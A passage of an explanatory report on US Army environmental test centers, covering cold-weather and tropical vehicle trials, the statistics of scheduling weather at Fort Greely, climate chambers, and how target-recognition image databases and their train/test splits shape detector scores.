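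Today the tropical test center owns no land and works with the permission of host countries. It has maintenance facilities in Panama and Suriname, according to Henderson's *Yuma Proving Ground and Arctic Regions Command Groups visit Tropic Regions* (2026). Much of its work is exposure testing, in which staff leave materials or whole vehicles outdoors and watch them decay. The U.S. Army's *Equipment vs. the environment* describes sites on a Caribbean breakwater, in coastal grass and in the Surinamese jungle. One staff member told the U.S. Army that customers see the effects of climate there five to ten times faster than elsewhere.

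### How the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle went through the centers

All three centers have tested the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle, a tracked carrier weighing about 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes). It replaces the M113, which the Army first fielded in 1962, and comes in five versions, including a mortar carrier and two medical vehicles.

The customer, usually the office that manages the purchase, first decides whether to test the whole vehicle or one part, such as a new engine. Test officers then work out the criteria for success or failure, taking them from the contract and military requirements where they can. Cold-weather criteria are often vague, according to the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Cold Regions Test of Tracked and Wheeled Vehicles* (2015). The center may write its own if everyone involved agrees.

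The 2015 document is a test operations procedure, the Army's name for a standard written method. It lists the courses and instruments that a cold-weather vehicle test needs, the error allowed in each measurement and the data to record. Using the same procedure each time lets testers compare a new vehicle with older ones. They can add or drop sections of the procedure to suit the vehicle, and they write up the adapted version as a test plan.

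Test officers should request soldiers a year before a test. New trails need thawed ground, so crews build them the summer before, and the environmental paperwork generally has to be finished by late spring. Soldiers may not operate the vehicle until the Army Evaluation Center issues a test-specific safety release describing the vehicle's hazards, its operating limits and the precautions to take.

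Before a cold-start test, the vehicle stands outdoors until its monitored parts are within about 3 °C of the air temperature, a step testers call a cold soak. It must start without help at temperatures down to −32 °C, and with a heating kit down to −46 °C. Because starting the engine warms everything else, testers plan the day around one soak. They start the engine, measure the force needed to work doors and switches, test the heater, check for toxic fumes and then drive. In one trial, a full crew sits inside in arctic clothing so that their breath forms as much frost as possible. In others, testers photograph the windshield or vision devices every five minutes as they clear.

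Testers at Fort Greely evaluated the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle during one of the milder winters, although the temperature still fell below −37 °C. The test officer said extreme cold came "in windows", so the team saved those hours for engine starts and long drives. Soldier Systems' *New Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle Shows Its Stuff* describes testers blowing cold air onto the engine through tubes before some starts. The vehicle covered more than 1,000 miles on roads and trails. Soldiers from another armored unit tried the ambulance version, riding as patients and checking how slippery the ramp became.

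During each part of the test, the team records air temperature, soil condition, frozen ground, snow and ice on the surface, and falling snow. The command's list of common instruments includes thermometers, wind gauges, a solar radiation sensor and cone-shaped probes that measure how firm the snow is. These instruments suit a traction test better than a camera test. For example, the list has no visibility meter, although the command notes that the list is not exhaustive.

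When something breaks or works badly, the tester writes a test incident report. If a vehicle's ramp closes too slowly at −40 °C, for example, the tester describes the fault and states whether the cold caused it or made it worse. The Army then classifies the incident under rules for that vehicle, which define the functions it must have and how much degradation is acceptable. Without these rules, reviewers might disagree about whether the slow ramp is a failure or just a nuisance.

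Testing in Panama also brought problems that no procedure covers. *AMPV undergoes intense testing at U.S. Army Tropic Regions Test Center* (Schauer, 2022) describes how the ship carrying the vehicle changed course just before it was due in October 2021. The center's logistician persuaded another port to unload the vehicle, and the team collected it in the middle of the night with a police escort. The vehicle then stood in the tropical climate for 60 days before testers began driving it. They deliberately left mud on it overnight, sampled its oil and other fluids, and kept a bulldozer ready in case it slid off the course. They could compare the results with data from Yuma and Alaska. In March 2026, Yuma staff were in Panama testing the vehicle again.

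Finally, evaluators combine the measurements and classified incidents into a report on whether the vehicle is effective, suitable and survivable. The Army uses this report when deciding whether to continue the program. The public accounts of these tests come from Army writers and give hardly any results. They are good evidence of how the centers work, but not of how often the vehicle failed or in what weather.

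### Procedures and instruments for autonomous vehicles

Someone has to notice a fault before they can file an incident report, but a detector gives no sign when it misses a truck. Testers can find the error only if they have an independent record, called ground truth, showing that the truck was there. Conventional vehicle tests need much less ground truth.

The U.S. Army's *Testing of Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Systems* (2008) covers safety and performance. The 2015 cold-weather procedure also rates the risks to these vehicles, and the command based its ratings on past tests. The procedure rates low temperature, falling snow and freezing rain, and snow or ice on the ground as critical. It gives no rating for fog, ice fog and whiteout, although it rates them as a moderate risk for electronics and communications. A remotely driven robot may well have coped with fog at short range, but the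 procedure should probably rate these conditions for a vehicle that has to find its own way.

The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Creation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Scenarios* (2020) describes a way to test perception directly. Testers make an accurate digital model of the course, then look for differences between it and the vehicle's own picture of its surroundings. They also record the software version, and if it changes, the test officer may decide to repeat earlier runs.

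For each obstacle, testers use the vehicle's internal data to check whether it observed the obstacle, recognized it and responded correctly. For example, a vehicle might stop correctly for a cyclist but label the cyclist as a post. A roadside observer would see only the correct stop, but the data would also show the labeling error, which could matter the next time because a cyclist, unlike a post, can move.

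The first run is on a straight, dry road in clear daylight with no obstacles. Testers then vary the maneuver, speed, weather, road condition, light, obstacle and surface. The command's lists of options for these variables give 630,000 combinations. Many make no sense, such as reversing at more than 55 miles per hour, but far too many remain to drive them all. The command therefore tells testers to use statistical design to choose a sample, and suggests simulation where appropriate.

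The procedure has limits for military perception. The Army's Aberdeen Test Center, in Maryland, wrote it to test whether autonomous vehicles could use public roads, so the surfaces are pavement and improved gravel, and the obstacles include children and cyclists but not camouflaged tanks. The digital model would also be hard to keep accurate on natural ground. In Panama, staff have to cut back the vegetation regularly to keep the courses open, and at Fort Greely, wind can quickly strip or bury a snowfield. After such changes, the team would have to survey the course again, or the vehicle might lose points for correctly reporting a snowdrift that is missing from the model.

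Yuma has bought equipment for staging encounters between autonomous vehicles and other cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Henderson (2022), in *Yuma Proving Ground at the forefront of autonomous vehicle testing*, describes robots that attach to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The staff can put one in an expendable car and send the car, with nobody on board, into the path of an autonomous vehicle. A cable-driven platform moves soft models of pedestrians and cyclists. Both systems can be timed precisely. The staff were still learning to use the equipment when Henderson wrote, and she reports no test results.

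The robots would be particularly useful for testing learned perception because they can repeat an encounter almost exactly. If the same car crosses at the same speed and distance at noon, at dusk and in dust, a change in the result is more likely to come from the light or the dust. This gives testers back some of the control they lose outside the chamber. However, a detector may recognize a soft dummy more or less easily than a real person, and a thermal camera may detect no body heat from it.

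### Recent tests of machines and of perception

Public accounts from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe whether equipment worked. *Arctic Mobility Sustainment System tested at US Army Arctic Regions Test Center* (Schauer, 2025) describes tests of sleds, shelters and clothing at Fort Greely. Accounts from the tropics describe the armored carrier and corrosion tests. None of the accounts from Alaska or the tropics reports a test of target recognition.

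Yuma comes closer because it tests so many drones. *Yuma Proving Ground remains at the forefront of Army transformation efforts* (Schauer, 2025) describes work there in 2023 and 2024 on "launched effects", expendable, partly autonomous drones that work together. Yuma also supplied realistic replicas of military vehicles, howitzers and air defense guns for a demonstration with soldiers in Washington State in August 2025. In early March 2026, it hosted an experiment that linked sensing and targeting with weapons, in which an Apache helicopter launched a drone (Schauer, 2026, *U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground hosts Concept Focused Warfighting Experiment*). Yuma is also the main range for federal agencies testing defenses against small drones (Schauer, 2026, *New CsUAS designation for U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground*).

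Perception must have played some part in these events, but the accounts do not give the number of targets present, the share that the software found or the number of false alarms. A drone can hit a target without recognizing it if a person supplies the position. The replicas would allow a recognition test, since the staff know where each one stands, but the accounts do not say whether anyone ran one. The Army has reason to keep recognition scores secret, because an enemy could learn from them how to hide, so the centers may test perception without publishing the results.

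An outsider cannot treat a test at all three centers as evidence that a detector works in three climates. Tests that need only a certain temperature can require different fallback plans from tests that need natural surroundings. When spring came early to Alaska, staff moved a test of arctic clothing to a chamber at Yuma cooled to −54 °C (Schauer, 2025, *All-Range Tactical Clothing system tested at Yuma Test Center*). The chamber gave the nine soldiers the cold they needed, but it would not have helped a team that needed snowy forest.

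### Access for companies, and ranges abroad

On August 7, 2026, the Army opened five ranges to private companies, including those without a government contract. They are West Cibola Range at Yuma, Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, Camp Shelby in Mississippi, Camp Grayling in Michigan and a range complex in Morocco, according to the U.S. Army's *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation* (2026). Companies apply through a website, and a staff member helps with scheduling. AP's *Army opens Michigan test range to small companies* (2026) quotes Army Secretary Dan Driscoll as saying access could previously take 12 to 18 months. He promised it within 30 days, although the Army's release says limited capacity may prevent companies from getting the place or dates they want.

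The program is aimed at drones, defenses against them, long-range weapons and cheap interceptors. *Army opens test ranges to private industry* (Sampson, 2026) reported that West Cibola was at first open only for drone and counter-drone tests. Neither Fort Greely nor the tropical center was on the list of ranges, though Driscoll suggested to reporters that more would follow (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Army promoted Camp Grayling in Michigan for tests under radio jamming, but the area also has snow and woods that are leafy in summer and bare in winter. A company developing a detector might learn more from several short visits there in different seasons than from one long stay in the desert.

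Other countries also have large ranges in harsh climates. Australia's Woomera range, in the South Australian desert, covers about 122,000 square kilometers, some 36 times the area of Yuma Proving Ground. Sweden's Vidsel range lies in northern forest just south of the Arctic Circle. Both are best known for aircraft and missile trials, which need a lot of empty land. Yuma, however, can test the same vehicle in desert, subarctic forest and jungle, with some of the same staff and test methods at each site.

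## Seasons and weather that a test cannot schedule

A test center can reserve a range, a crew and a vehicle for a particular week, but the weather it needs may not occur that week. How much this matters depends on how often that weather occurs, how long it lasts and how far ahead it can be forecast. The Army calculated the odds of cold weather at Fort Greely, Alaska, in some detail. The same reasoning applies to fog, fresh snow and other conditions that affect cameras more than cold does.

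### Fifteen winters at Fort Greely

*Environmental Guide for Arctic Testing Activities at Fort Greely, Alaska* (Sands, Ohman and Sanger, 1971) used records from 15 winters between 1954 and 1968. The test center counted a day as suitable for cold testing if the temperature fell to −25 °F (−32 °C) or lower at any point. The Army regulation then in force specified six continuous hours at that temperature, but this usually made little difference. In January, the warmest part of the day averaged only 3.3 °F above the coldest part, so a cold day tended to stay cold for hours.

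The number of suitable days ranged from 13 in the winter of 1959–60 to 44 in 1955–56. The temperature at the test center never reached −70 °F (−57 °C), the regulation's design value for extreme cold. That value was realistic for Alaska, since Prospect Creek reached −80 °F in January 1971, according to the UAF Geophysical Institute's *Dangerous cold across the land*.

Less extreme design values are also hard to encounter in the field. *US Army, Navy research labs team up to combat Arctic cold* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the Department of Defense still needs equipment that works at −50 °F (−46 °C). At Big Delta, the main weather station at the fort, the temperature fell that low on 3 percent of winter days between 1942 and 1954, and half of the winters had no such day.

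The abstract of the 1971 guide wrongly gives the chance of a −25 °F minimum as "only one in fifteen" for any date from November 13 to March 18. At those odds, the 126-day season would have averaged about eight suitable days (126 ÷ 15), fewer than any of the 15 winters had. In the body of the guide, Sands and colleagues define the season as the dates on which the chance was at least one in fifteen. With 15 winters of records, that is the smallest possible chance above zero, because it means a date was cold enough in just one winter.

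A limit of two winters in fifteen shortened the main season to November 22 through January 21, with a few separate periods later, such as February 10 to 23. Fifteen winters are too few to support such precise dates. If a date has a one-in-five chance of being cold enough each winter, there is about a one-in-six chance that a 15-winter record would show it cold in only one winter or none, and it would drop out of the season by luck. Late January falls outside the shorter season, yet the National Weather Service's *Big Delta Climate Reference* lists −63 °F on January 30, 1947.

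Sands and colleagues advised testers to take any chance of cold in middle to late November. By February and March, cold spells were shorter, and the stronger sun could heat equipment without showing up in the air temperature. Later National Weather Service records support the point about cold spells. Between February 15 and the end of the month, they list only one day when the temperature stayed at or below −25 °F all day, February 20, 1974. The solar heating matters especially for thermal cameras.

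### The chance that a ten-day visit meets its weather

Over a 126-day season, 13 suitable days is a rate of about 10 percent and 44 is about 35 percent. If each day's weather were independent of the day before, a team staying for ten days could work out its chances from that rate, *p*:

chance of at least one suitable day = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

This gives about 66 percent for the winter with 13 suitable days and 99 percent for the winter with 44. A planner could reasonably accept either.

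Cold at Fort Greely comes in spells. The longest occur when a trough of low pressure high in the atmosphere stalls east of central Alaska and clear, cold air settles over the interior behind it. They often end when warmer wind comes down from the mountains through Isabel Pass. At any given hour in January, temperatures at Big Delta had a standard deviation of about 18 °F, roughly four times the July figure for Yuma. Most of that variation comes from changes of air mass, which can take days.

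To see the effect, suppose that suitable days come in spells averaging four days, and that a new spell is equally likely to begin after any unsuitable day. The winter with 13 suitable days then has 3.25 spells spread over 113 unsuitable days, so the chance that a spell starts on the next day, *s*, is about 2.9 percent. In the winter with 44 suitable days, it is about 13.4 percent. A team sees no suitable day if it arrives on an unsuitable one and no spell starts during the nine days after that:

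chance of no suitable day = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*)^9

| Suitable days in the winter | Chance if days are independent | Chance with four-day spells | Chance with eight-day spells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 66% | 31% | 21% |
| 44 | 99% | 82% | 65% |

A ten-day visit still gets the same number of suitable days on average, about one in the first winter and 3.5 in the second. But those days are concentrated in fewer visits, so some teams get a week of deep cold and others get none. A team that gets a cold spell may also learn less than the number of cold days suggests, because days in the same spell can have similar sky, wind and snow.

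The four-day figure is an assumption, but the guide contains data for checking it. Between 1942 and 1954, the temperature at Big Delta fell to −40 °F on 11 percent of days from December to February. If each day's chance of reaching −40 °F were independent of the other days, about 97 percent of those months would have had at least one such day, but only 61 percent did. Cold spells averaging between four and five days would produce roughly that result. Independence would also make a −40 °F day almost certain over a whole winter, but only 83 percent of winters had one.

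In 2012, a visiting team that came in February would have missed the extreme cold of January. The Alaska Climate Research Center's *Delta Junction January 2012* (2012) reports a January average of −21.4 °F at Big Delta, with six days at −40 °F or colder and a low of −50 °F on the 29th. The center's *Delta Junction February 2012* (2012) gives a low of −21 °F for February, so no day that month was cold enough. On February 10, the start of one of the guide's better late periods, the temperature reached 42 °F (6 °C).

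### How warming has changed the odds

The 15 winters in the guide came before Alaska's climate changed markedly. According to the Alaska Climate Research Center's *Climate Change in Alaska*, winters at Delta Junction, the town next to Fort Greely, warmed by 9.4 °F from 1949 to 2020 but by only 2.1 °F from 1976 to 2020. Much of the warming came abruptly in 1976, when the Pacific Decadal Oscillation, a slow pattern of change in the North Pacific, entered a phase that tends to bring more warm southerly air to Alaska in winter.

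January at Big Delta averaged about −5.7 °F in the 1950s, based on the three-hourly figures in the guide, and −1.0 °F in the later average that the National Weather Service lists. If temperatures in both periods follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 °F, the share of January hours at or below −25 °F falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent. By this rough calculation, a rise of less than 5 °F in the average would remove about a third of those hours. A new count of days suitable for testing would be better evidence, since real temperatures need not follow a bell curve.

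Alaska Public Media's *Fairbanks famously severe cold snaps are getting less cold and more rare* (2019) reports that weeks averaging −40 °F or colder had also become milder and less frequent over some 80 years in Fairbanks, about 100 miles from the fort. The climatologist Rick Thoman, who looked for such weeks in Fairbanks, attributed the change partly to climate change and partly to the growth of the city. Urban growth is unlikely to explain the change at the fort, because the winter warming trend was larger at Big Delta than at Fairbanks airport, according to *Fairbanks temperature trends part 2* (2014). Changes of instruments or sites may have affected both trends, however.

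Individual winters can still go against the trend. In early 2025, the winter at Fort Greely was unusually warm, and a test officer told Schauer that teams were traveling farther to find enough snow. The following winter was the coldest in Fairbanks in more than a century of records, averaging almost −14 °F from December to March (KUAC, *Weather Service*, 2026). Fairbanks had more than 30 nights at −40 °F (Lada, *Alaska city has first above-freezing day since Halloween*, 2026). Delta Junction had its coldest March on record (UAF Geophysical Institute, *Alaska climate report*, 2026), so a team that came late that season would still have had cold weather for its tests.

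A ridge of high pressure over the Bering Sea had kept cold air over the interior for months. A National Weather Service meteorologist told KUAC that no one could predict whether the next winter would be as cold. Planners can therefore use the warming trend to judge how many winters a program may need, but it is of very little use for predicting conditions in the particular winter they have scheduled.

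### Conditions that matter to learned perception

A team testing a detector has to wait for more kinds of weather than a team testing an engine, and many of those conditions can't be defined by a threshold as simple as −25 °F.

First snow, the spring thaw and leaf fall come every year, but their dates can vary by more days than they last. Suppose patchy snow lasts five days and is equally likely to begin on any of 30 dates. A test team that visits for ten days in the middle of that period has a 47 percent chance of seeing at least one day of patchy snow, but only a 20 percent chance of seeing all five. The full sequence matters because the ground changes daily, from mostly white to mostly dark, and a detector might do well on the first day and poorly on the third.

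Thaws also interrupt the winter. Between 1942 and 1954, the temperature at Big Delta rose to freezing at least once in 58 percent of winter months, almost as many as had a −40 °F day. A team that books a month there for deep cold is therefore almost as likely to get a thaw as a −40 °F day. Sands and colleagues treated thaws as a nuisance because they made roads impassable and forced crews to change lubricants, but a perception team might welcome one.

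Other conditions may not occur at all in a given year, or may last only a few hours. Observers at Fort Greely recorded ice fog restricting visibility 347 times in 18 Januaries, or in about 2.5 percent of hours, and blowing snow fewer than 60 times. From December to February, falling snow or other precipitation cut visibility to less than a mile under half a percent of the time. That is less than 11 hours in a winter, and much of it would be in darkness. Ice fog may also have become less common. The UAF Geophysical Institute notes that it is now rare in Fairbanks, because it needs air colder than about −30 °F.

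Dust storms pose a similar problem in the desert. Yuma's staff can raise dust at any time by driving vehicles over their tilled course, but the plume is local and soon settles. A dust storm can dim the sun and hide the background for miles.

Combinations of conditions are harder still to schedule, even when each condition is common. For a test that needs a low sun on fresh snow, the sun's position is predictable for any date, but the snow and a clear sky are uncertain. The moon's position is also predictable, and the guide lists its phases through 1980 because moonlight on snow is bright enough for testing from about four days before full moon to four days after.

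Snow fell at Fort Greely on an average of 8.1 days in January. Snowy weather there usually brings cloud, so snow and a clear sky fall on the same day less often than they would by chance. If a quarter of January days were clear (an invented figure), chance alone would give about two days with both, and the actual number would be lower. Testers may have to hope that the sky clears the next day, before wind moves the light, dry snow.

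Conditions can also occur together more often than you would expect from multiplying their separate probabilities. Ice fog becomes much more likely as the temperature falls from −25 to −45 °F, which is also the best range for cold testing. Sands and colleagues advised artillery testers to position their guns so that the wind carried the fog out of the line of sight. A camera team could instead let the fog drift between the camera and a target.

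Finally, the conditions a team needs may occur where or when it cannot test. The US Army's severe cold category includes northeastern Siberia, where the Army cannot test. A range may also bar driving or firing while protected animals breed, and if the breeding season coincides with the spring thaw, the team misses the thaw every year. In the worst whiteouts at Fort Greely, traffic stops or becomes extremely hazardous, so the crew may have to stay indoors during the conditions it came to test in.

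Sites with a similar environment can partly substitute for countries that are closed to testing. They do not help when safety rules forbid driving in a whiteout, because a whiteout is just as dangerous there. A team could instead park vehicles, record their positions, and leave a fixed camera running that is aimed at them.

### Waiting, moving and standing by

The simplest remedy is to stay longer. The Army drove one version of the M1 Abrams tank more than 2,000 miles at Fort Greely across three seasons of subarctic weather, according to the U.S. Army's *Latest iteration of M1 Abrams main battle tank wraps up testing*. The time needed depends on the winter. If suitable weather comes in four-day spells, a team would need about two weeks for a 90 percent chance of a suitable day in the winter that had 44 such days, but about 11 weeks in the winter that had 13. The team has to book its soldiers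 and range a year ahead, without knowing which kind of winter it will get.

Waiting works well for leaf fall and the spring thaw, which happen every year, but it is a poor way to find rare fog. Developers may also retrain the detector during a long wait, so the team has to keep the old version running or record the sensor data for later use. If the team records for a full year, it can run a later detector on the same images, but the recordings will not include a whiteout if none occurred that year.

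Moving the test can help over surprisingly short distances. Cold air collects in low ground, and during cold spells Bolio Lake, a test site at Fort Greely, was often 10 to 15 °F colder than the main weather station. When the whole area was too warm, the center sent people and equipment up the Tanana valley to Northway. Figures from the guide show how much this improved the odds of a −40 °F day:

| Station | Winter days with −40 °F | Winter months with at least one such day | Winters with at least one such day |
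|---|---|---|---|
| Big Delta | 11% | 61% | 83% |
| Northway | 20% | 67% | 92% |
| Fort Yukon | 28% | 92% | 100% |

Northway had almost twice as many −40 °F days as Big Delta, but the extra days mostly fell in months that already had some, so the chance of getting at least one in a given month was only slightly higher. This made Northway more suitable for continuing a cold test than for starting one. Fort Yukon, north of the Arctic Circle, had a much better chance of such days, but no highway reached it.

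The coldest site is often the wrong choice for a perception test, because the ground in the far north may freeze and thaw only once a year. The U.S. Army Developmental Test Command notes that thaws are common throughout the winter in milder continental climates. A team that needs patchy snow could therefore get several chances in one winter at Camp Grayling in Michigan. But the sun is higher there than in Alaska and the trees are different, so the images would not show how the detector performs during an Alaskan thaw.

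A standby team waits at home and leaves when the forecast is right. This costs less than months on site, but the weather has to last until the team arrives. If each day of a spell has a one-in-four chance of being the last, spells last four days on average, and a team that arrives two days after one starts has about a 56 percent chance of finding it still going. Those odds are reasonable for cold. Ice fog or a heavy snow shower may last only hours, so the standby team would have to be at the test center already, with the cameras mounted and the targets in place.

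Test officers at Fort Greely save the coldest hours for engine starts and spend milder days on other work. A perception team could likewise keep a list of the conditions it wants and change the day's plan when one appears. This requires a flexible range schedule, and it favors conditions that people readily notice, such as fog, over those that are easy to miss, such as a slightly wet road or a thin layer of frost.

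### Weather chambers and artificial snow

Testers using a climatic chamber don't have to wait for the weather. Soldier Systems describes a July test at the McKinley laboratory in Florida, where engineers looked for leaks, cold spots and cracked fabric in medical shelters meant for arctic use. Ryerson and colleagues accept laboratory tests for extreme values that a short outdoor test may miss.

Camera tests need chambers that produce fog, rain or snow, not just cold. Like cold chambers, these let engineers repeat a test, for example by photographing the same target in clear air, thin fog and thick fog without moving anything.

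The main difficulty is distance. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which a dark object keeps 2 percent of its contrast with the sky behind it. In uniform fog, the contrast left at any other distance is

remaining contrast = 0.02^(distance ÷ visibility)

A truck 300 meters away in fog with a visibility of 500 meters keeps about 10 percent of its contrast. A chamber 30 meters long can match this with fog ten times as thick, which has a visibility of 50 meters. But at a tenth of the distance, the truck looks ten times as wide and as tall, so a detector may find it easily. A one-tenth scale model would restore the apparent size, but the detector might react to the model's surface or to the chamber walls behind it.

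Natural light and particles are also hard to reproduce in a chamber. Outdoors, light from the whole sky illuminates fog, while a chamber uses lamps. Water droplets scatter light slightly differently from the crystals in ice fog. Spray nozzles may produce drops of the wrong size or speed, which changes the streaks that rain leaves in an image. A chamber test can show that a certain loss of contrast defeats the detector, but engineers should be more careful about using the result to predict a detection rate in a real forest. Computer simulation avoids the physical limits of a chamber, but it also has to be checked against field images.

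Artificial snow lets testers keep the real landscape. The center at Fort Greely already had manufactured ice fields and snow rinks in the 2000s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military Gear Gets Extreme Tests*. These suit tests of tires and boots, which depend mainly on the surface, but a white pad among bare trees is an odd scene for a camera. Natural snow at Fort Greely is also so light that about 20 inches of it melt to one inch of water, whereas snow machines freeze sprayed droplets into small, dense grains that may drift less and lie differently on a hood or windshield.

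Testers could still learn from machine-made snow by parking two identical trucks side by side in the open and covering only one with it. If the detector finds the bare truck and misses the other from the same distance, the snow on the vehicle is the likely cause. The team could run this test on any freezing day, then repeat it after the next natural snowfall, when the trees and the ground are white too.

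## Field collections behind target-recognition image databases

Armies have long collected field images, mainly to develop automatic target recognition (ATR), the military name for software that finds and identifies vehicles or people in sensor images. They can reuse the images after the weather has changed. Testers also need ground truth and weather records, so these collections take far more planning than ordinary filming. They usually cover few places, and a large number of images can make them look more varied than they are.

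### Making an instrumented collection

The detector's intended use determines which targets the collection must include. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) states that, for a tank gunner's infrared sight, developers need images of every threat vehicle, in all its variants and poses, against all relevant backgrounds. A vehicle's appearance also depends on the season, the time of day, and whether it is parked, moving, firing, camouflaged or wet from rain. Nobody can collect every combination. Ratches, a former chief scientist of the US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate, writes that planners must choose a sample, and that government evaluators and companies usually argue over whether it is representative.

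The team can film a vehicle from every side by having it drive in a circle in front of a fixed camera, then repeat the circle at set distances. Technicians calibrate a thermal camera by pointing it at plates of known temperature, which lets them convert pixel values into measurements of heat radiation. Without calibration, a tank that looks brighter than it did the day before may be hotter, or the camera may have automatically adjusted the image brightness.

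A satellite-navigation receiver on the vehicle can log its position throughout the run. If the team has also surveyed the camera's position and direction, software can calculate a box where the vehicle should appear in each frame. A 1-meter error in the vehicle's position moves the box by about a seventh of the length of a 7-meter vehicle, whatever the range. An error in the camera's direction moves the box by a fixed number of pixels, so it matters more for distant vehicles, which look smaller.

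Other staff record the weather and the ground. In September 1990, two US Army Corps of Engineers laboratories spent two weeks documenting site conditions at Yuma for a flight test of SADARM, a munition designed to find and attack armored vehicles (Curtis, Clark and colleagues, 1993). The team also needs runs by day and night because thermal contrast can reverse between them, as it can for the T-72 tank (Nextgov, *Site trains soldiers on battlefield IDs*, 2000).

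The next step is labeling, in which a person may draw boxes on some of the frames and let a tracking program fill in the rest. To score a detector, testers define a small region around each true target and count detections inside it as hits and any others as false alarms. They then lower the detector's confidence threshold for reporting a target and plot hits against false alarms as both rise. For ground sensors, they usually count false alarms per square degree of the camera's view. Walters (2001), in *Development of imagery sets and performance evaluation methods for MTI*, treats image capture, ground truth and scoring as separate problems that the Night Vision directorate had to solve before it could evaluate recognition software for scouts' thermal sights.

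Military infrared images are typically classified, as are the specifications of the cameras. According to Ratches, university groups with foreign students therefore could not get the images, and developers worked with civilian vehicles on American highways instead. The directorate made one collection with unclassified cameras so that it could release the images.

### What the Night Vision directorate's database contains

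SENSIAC, a Defense Department information center for military sensing, released the resulting ATR Algorithm Development Image Database to the public on August 1, 2008, for several hundred dollars. DSIAC, the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center, now distributes it as a 185-gigabyte download. It comes with weather data, ground truth, photographs of the targets, a user's guide, and calculated temperature differences between targets and background.

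| Feature | Contents |
|---|---|
| Year of collection | 2006 |
| Terrain | One valley of dry scrubland |
| Vehicles and guns | Pickup truck, sport utility vehicle, seven military vehicles, one towed gun |
| People | Slow and fast walkers |
| Ranges for vehicles | Nine, from 1,000 to 5,000 meters in steps of 500 |
| Lighting | Day and night in mid-wave infrared; day only in visible light |
| Runs | About 189 infrared and 97 visible, each about a minute long |
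| Frames | About 515,000 |

*Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (Mital, Malzard and colleagues, 2024) gives the year. *Long-Range Thermal Target Detection in Data-Limited Settings Using Restricted Receptive Fields* (Poster, Hu and Nasrabadi, 2023) describes the site but does not name the valley.

The frame total comes from multiplying the run counts in *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) by 1,800 frames per run. *FDCT* (2025) gives the same two subtotals but assigns the larger one to visible light, which is probably a mix-up, since only the infrared camera ran at night. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) instead gives a total of 600,000.

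Each target moved around a circle 100 meters across, while the cameras watched from slightly higher ground. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) gives the vehicles' speed as 10 miles per hour. At that speed a lap takes about 70 seconds, so a one-minute run would cover about 85 percent of the circle. *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-wave Infrared Images using Deep Learning* (2020) describes two full circles in each video, which would require about 23 miles per hour. Either way, a run shows the vehicle from most sides. The towed gun is an exception. It always appears with the MT-LB, an armored carrier, and one often hides the other, so Mital and colleagues left both out of their experiments.

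The tracking program that labeled the images sometimes drifted off distant targets until the next hand-labeled frame. Poster and colleagues replaced its boxes with ones calculated from position data. The average target was about 61 pixels wide at 1 kilometer but only 12 at 5 kilometers, so a five-pixel error that hardly matters at 1 kilometer shifts the box by about 40 percent of the target's width at 5 kilometers.

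The database therefore has one terrain, one dry climate and two kinds of lighting. Its users mention only one year of collection and no change of season. Poster and colleagues describe the images as unobstructed views in favorable conditions, so the database is unlikely to include fog, rain, snow or tanks half hidden by trees. The most difficult conditions reported in *Deep Learning-Based Target Tracking and Classification for Low Quality Videos* (Kwan, Chou and colleagues, 2019) are shimmer from desert heat, dust raised by the vehicles and some camera movement. Ratches welcomed the release but noted that it covered a single scenario.

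### How the scores depend on the split

Developers have to divide a database into training and test images. The simplest method is to put randomly chosen or regularly spaced frames from every run into each set. Every test image then has close neighbors in the training set.

In *A comparison of target detection algorithms using DSIAC ATR algorithm development data*, Mahalanobis and McIntosh (2019) trained Faster R-CNN, a widely used learned detector, on every hundredth frame and compared it with an older technique based on mathematical filters. On 19,800 difficult images with small, low-contrast targets, Faster R-CNN found 80 percent of targets with 0.01 false alarms per square degree. The older technique found 45 percent with 40 times as many false alarms. This was good evidence that learned detectors had overtaken filters on this database. But the camera took 30 frames a second, so every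 test frame was within about 1.7 seconds of a training frame from the same run.

Later detectors trained and tested on the same runs scored above 96 even at the farthest ranges, where a person can barely see the targets. Poster and colleagues suspected that the test was too easy. They trained detectors on the runs at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilometers, then tested them on unused frames from those runs and on the runs at the ranges in between.

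They scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the vehicles, names them correctly and raises fewer false alarms. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two boxes covered together. The table compares two general-purpose detectors, YOLOv5s and a version of Faster R-CNN, with one that Poster and colleagues designed for small targets.

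| Range | Range used in training? | YOLOv5s | Faster R-CNN | Small-target detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1.5 km | No | 96.6 | 88.8 | 99.5 |
| 2 km | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2.5 km | No | 44.8 | 54.2 | 67.2 |
| 3 km | Yes | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.7 |
| 3.5 km | No | 77.2 | 76.8 | 84.4 |
| 4 km | Yes | 93.3 | 92.6 | 95.2 |
| 4.5 km | No | 19.4 | 18.0 | 27.3 |
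| 5 km | Yes | 75.7 | 71.9 | 87.4 |

Distance can't explain this pattern. YOLOv5s scored 75.7 at 5 kilometers, where targets are smallest, but only 19.4 at 4.5 kilometers. It also did worse at 2.5 kilometers than at 3.5.

Poster and colleagues found that the backgrounds likely explain the 2.5-kilometer result. The images from 3 to 4.5 kilometers all show the same view of the valley, so a detector tested at 3.5 kilometers had already seen that view in training, whereas the view at 2.5 kilometers was new. To check, they copied a tank that YOLOv5s had detected and pasted it elsewhere in the same image. The detector missed most of the copies until they included a large square of the original ground, 100 pixels on a side, around each one, so it had partly learned the places where tanks appeared.

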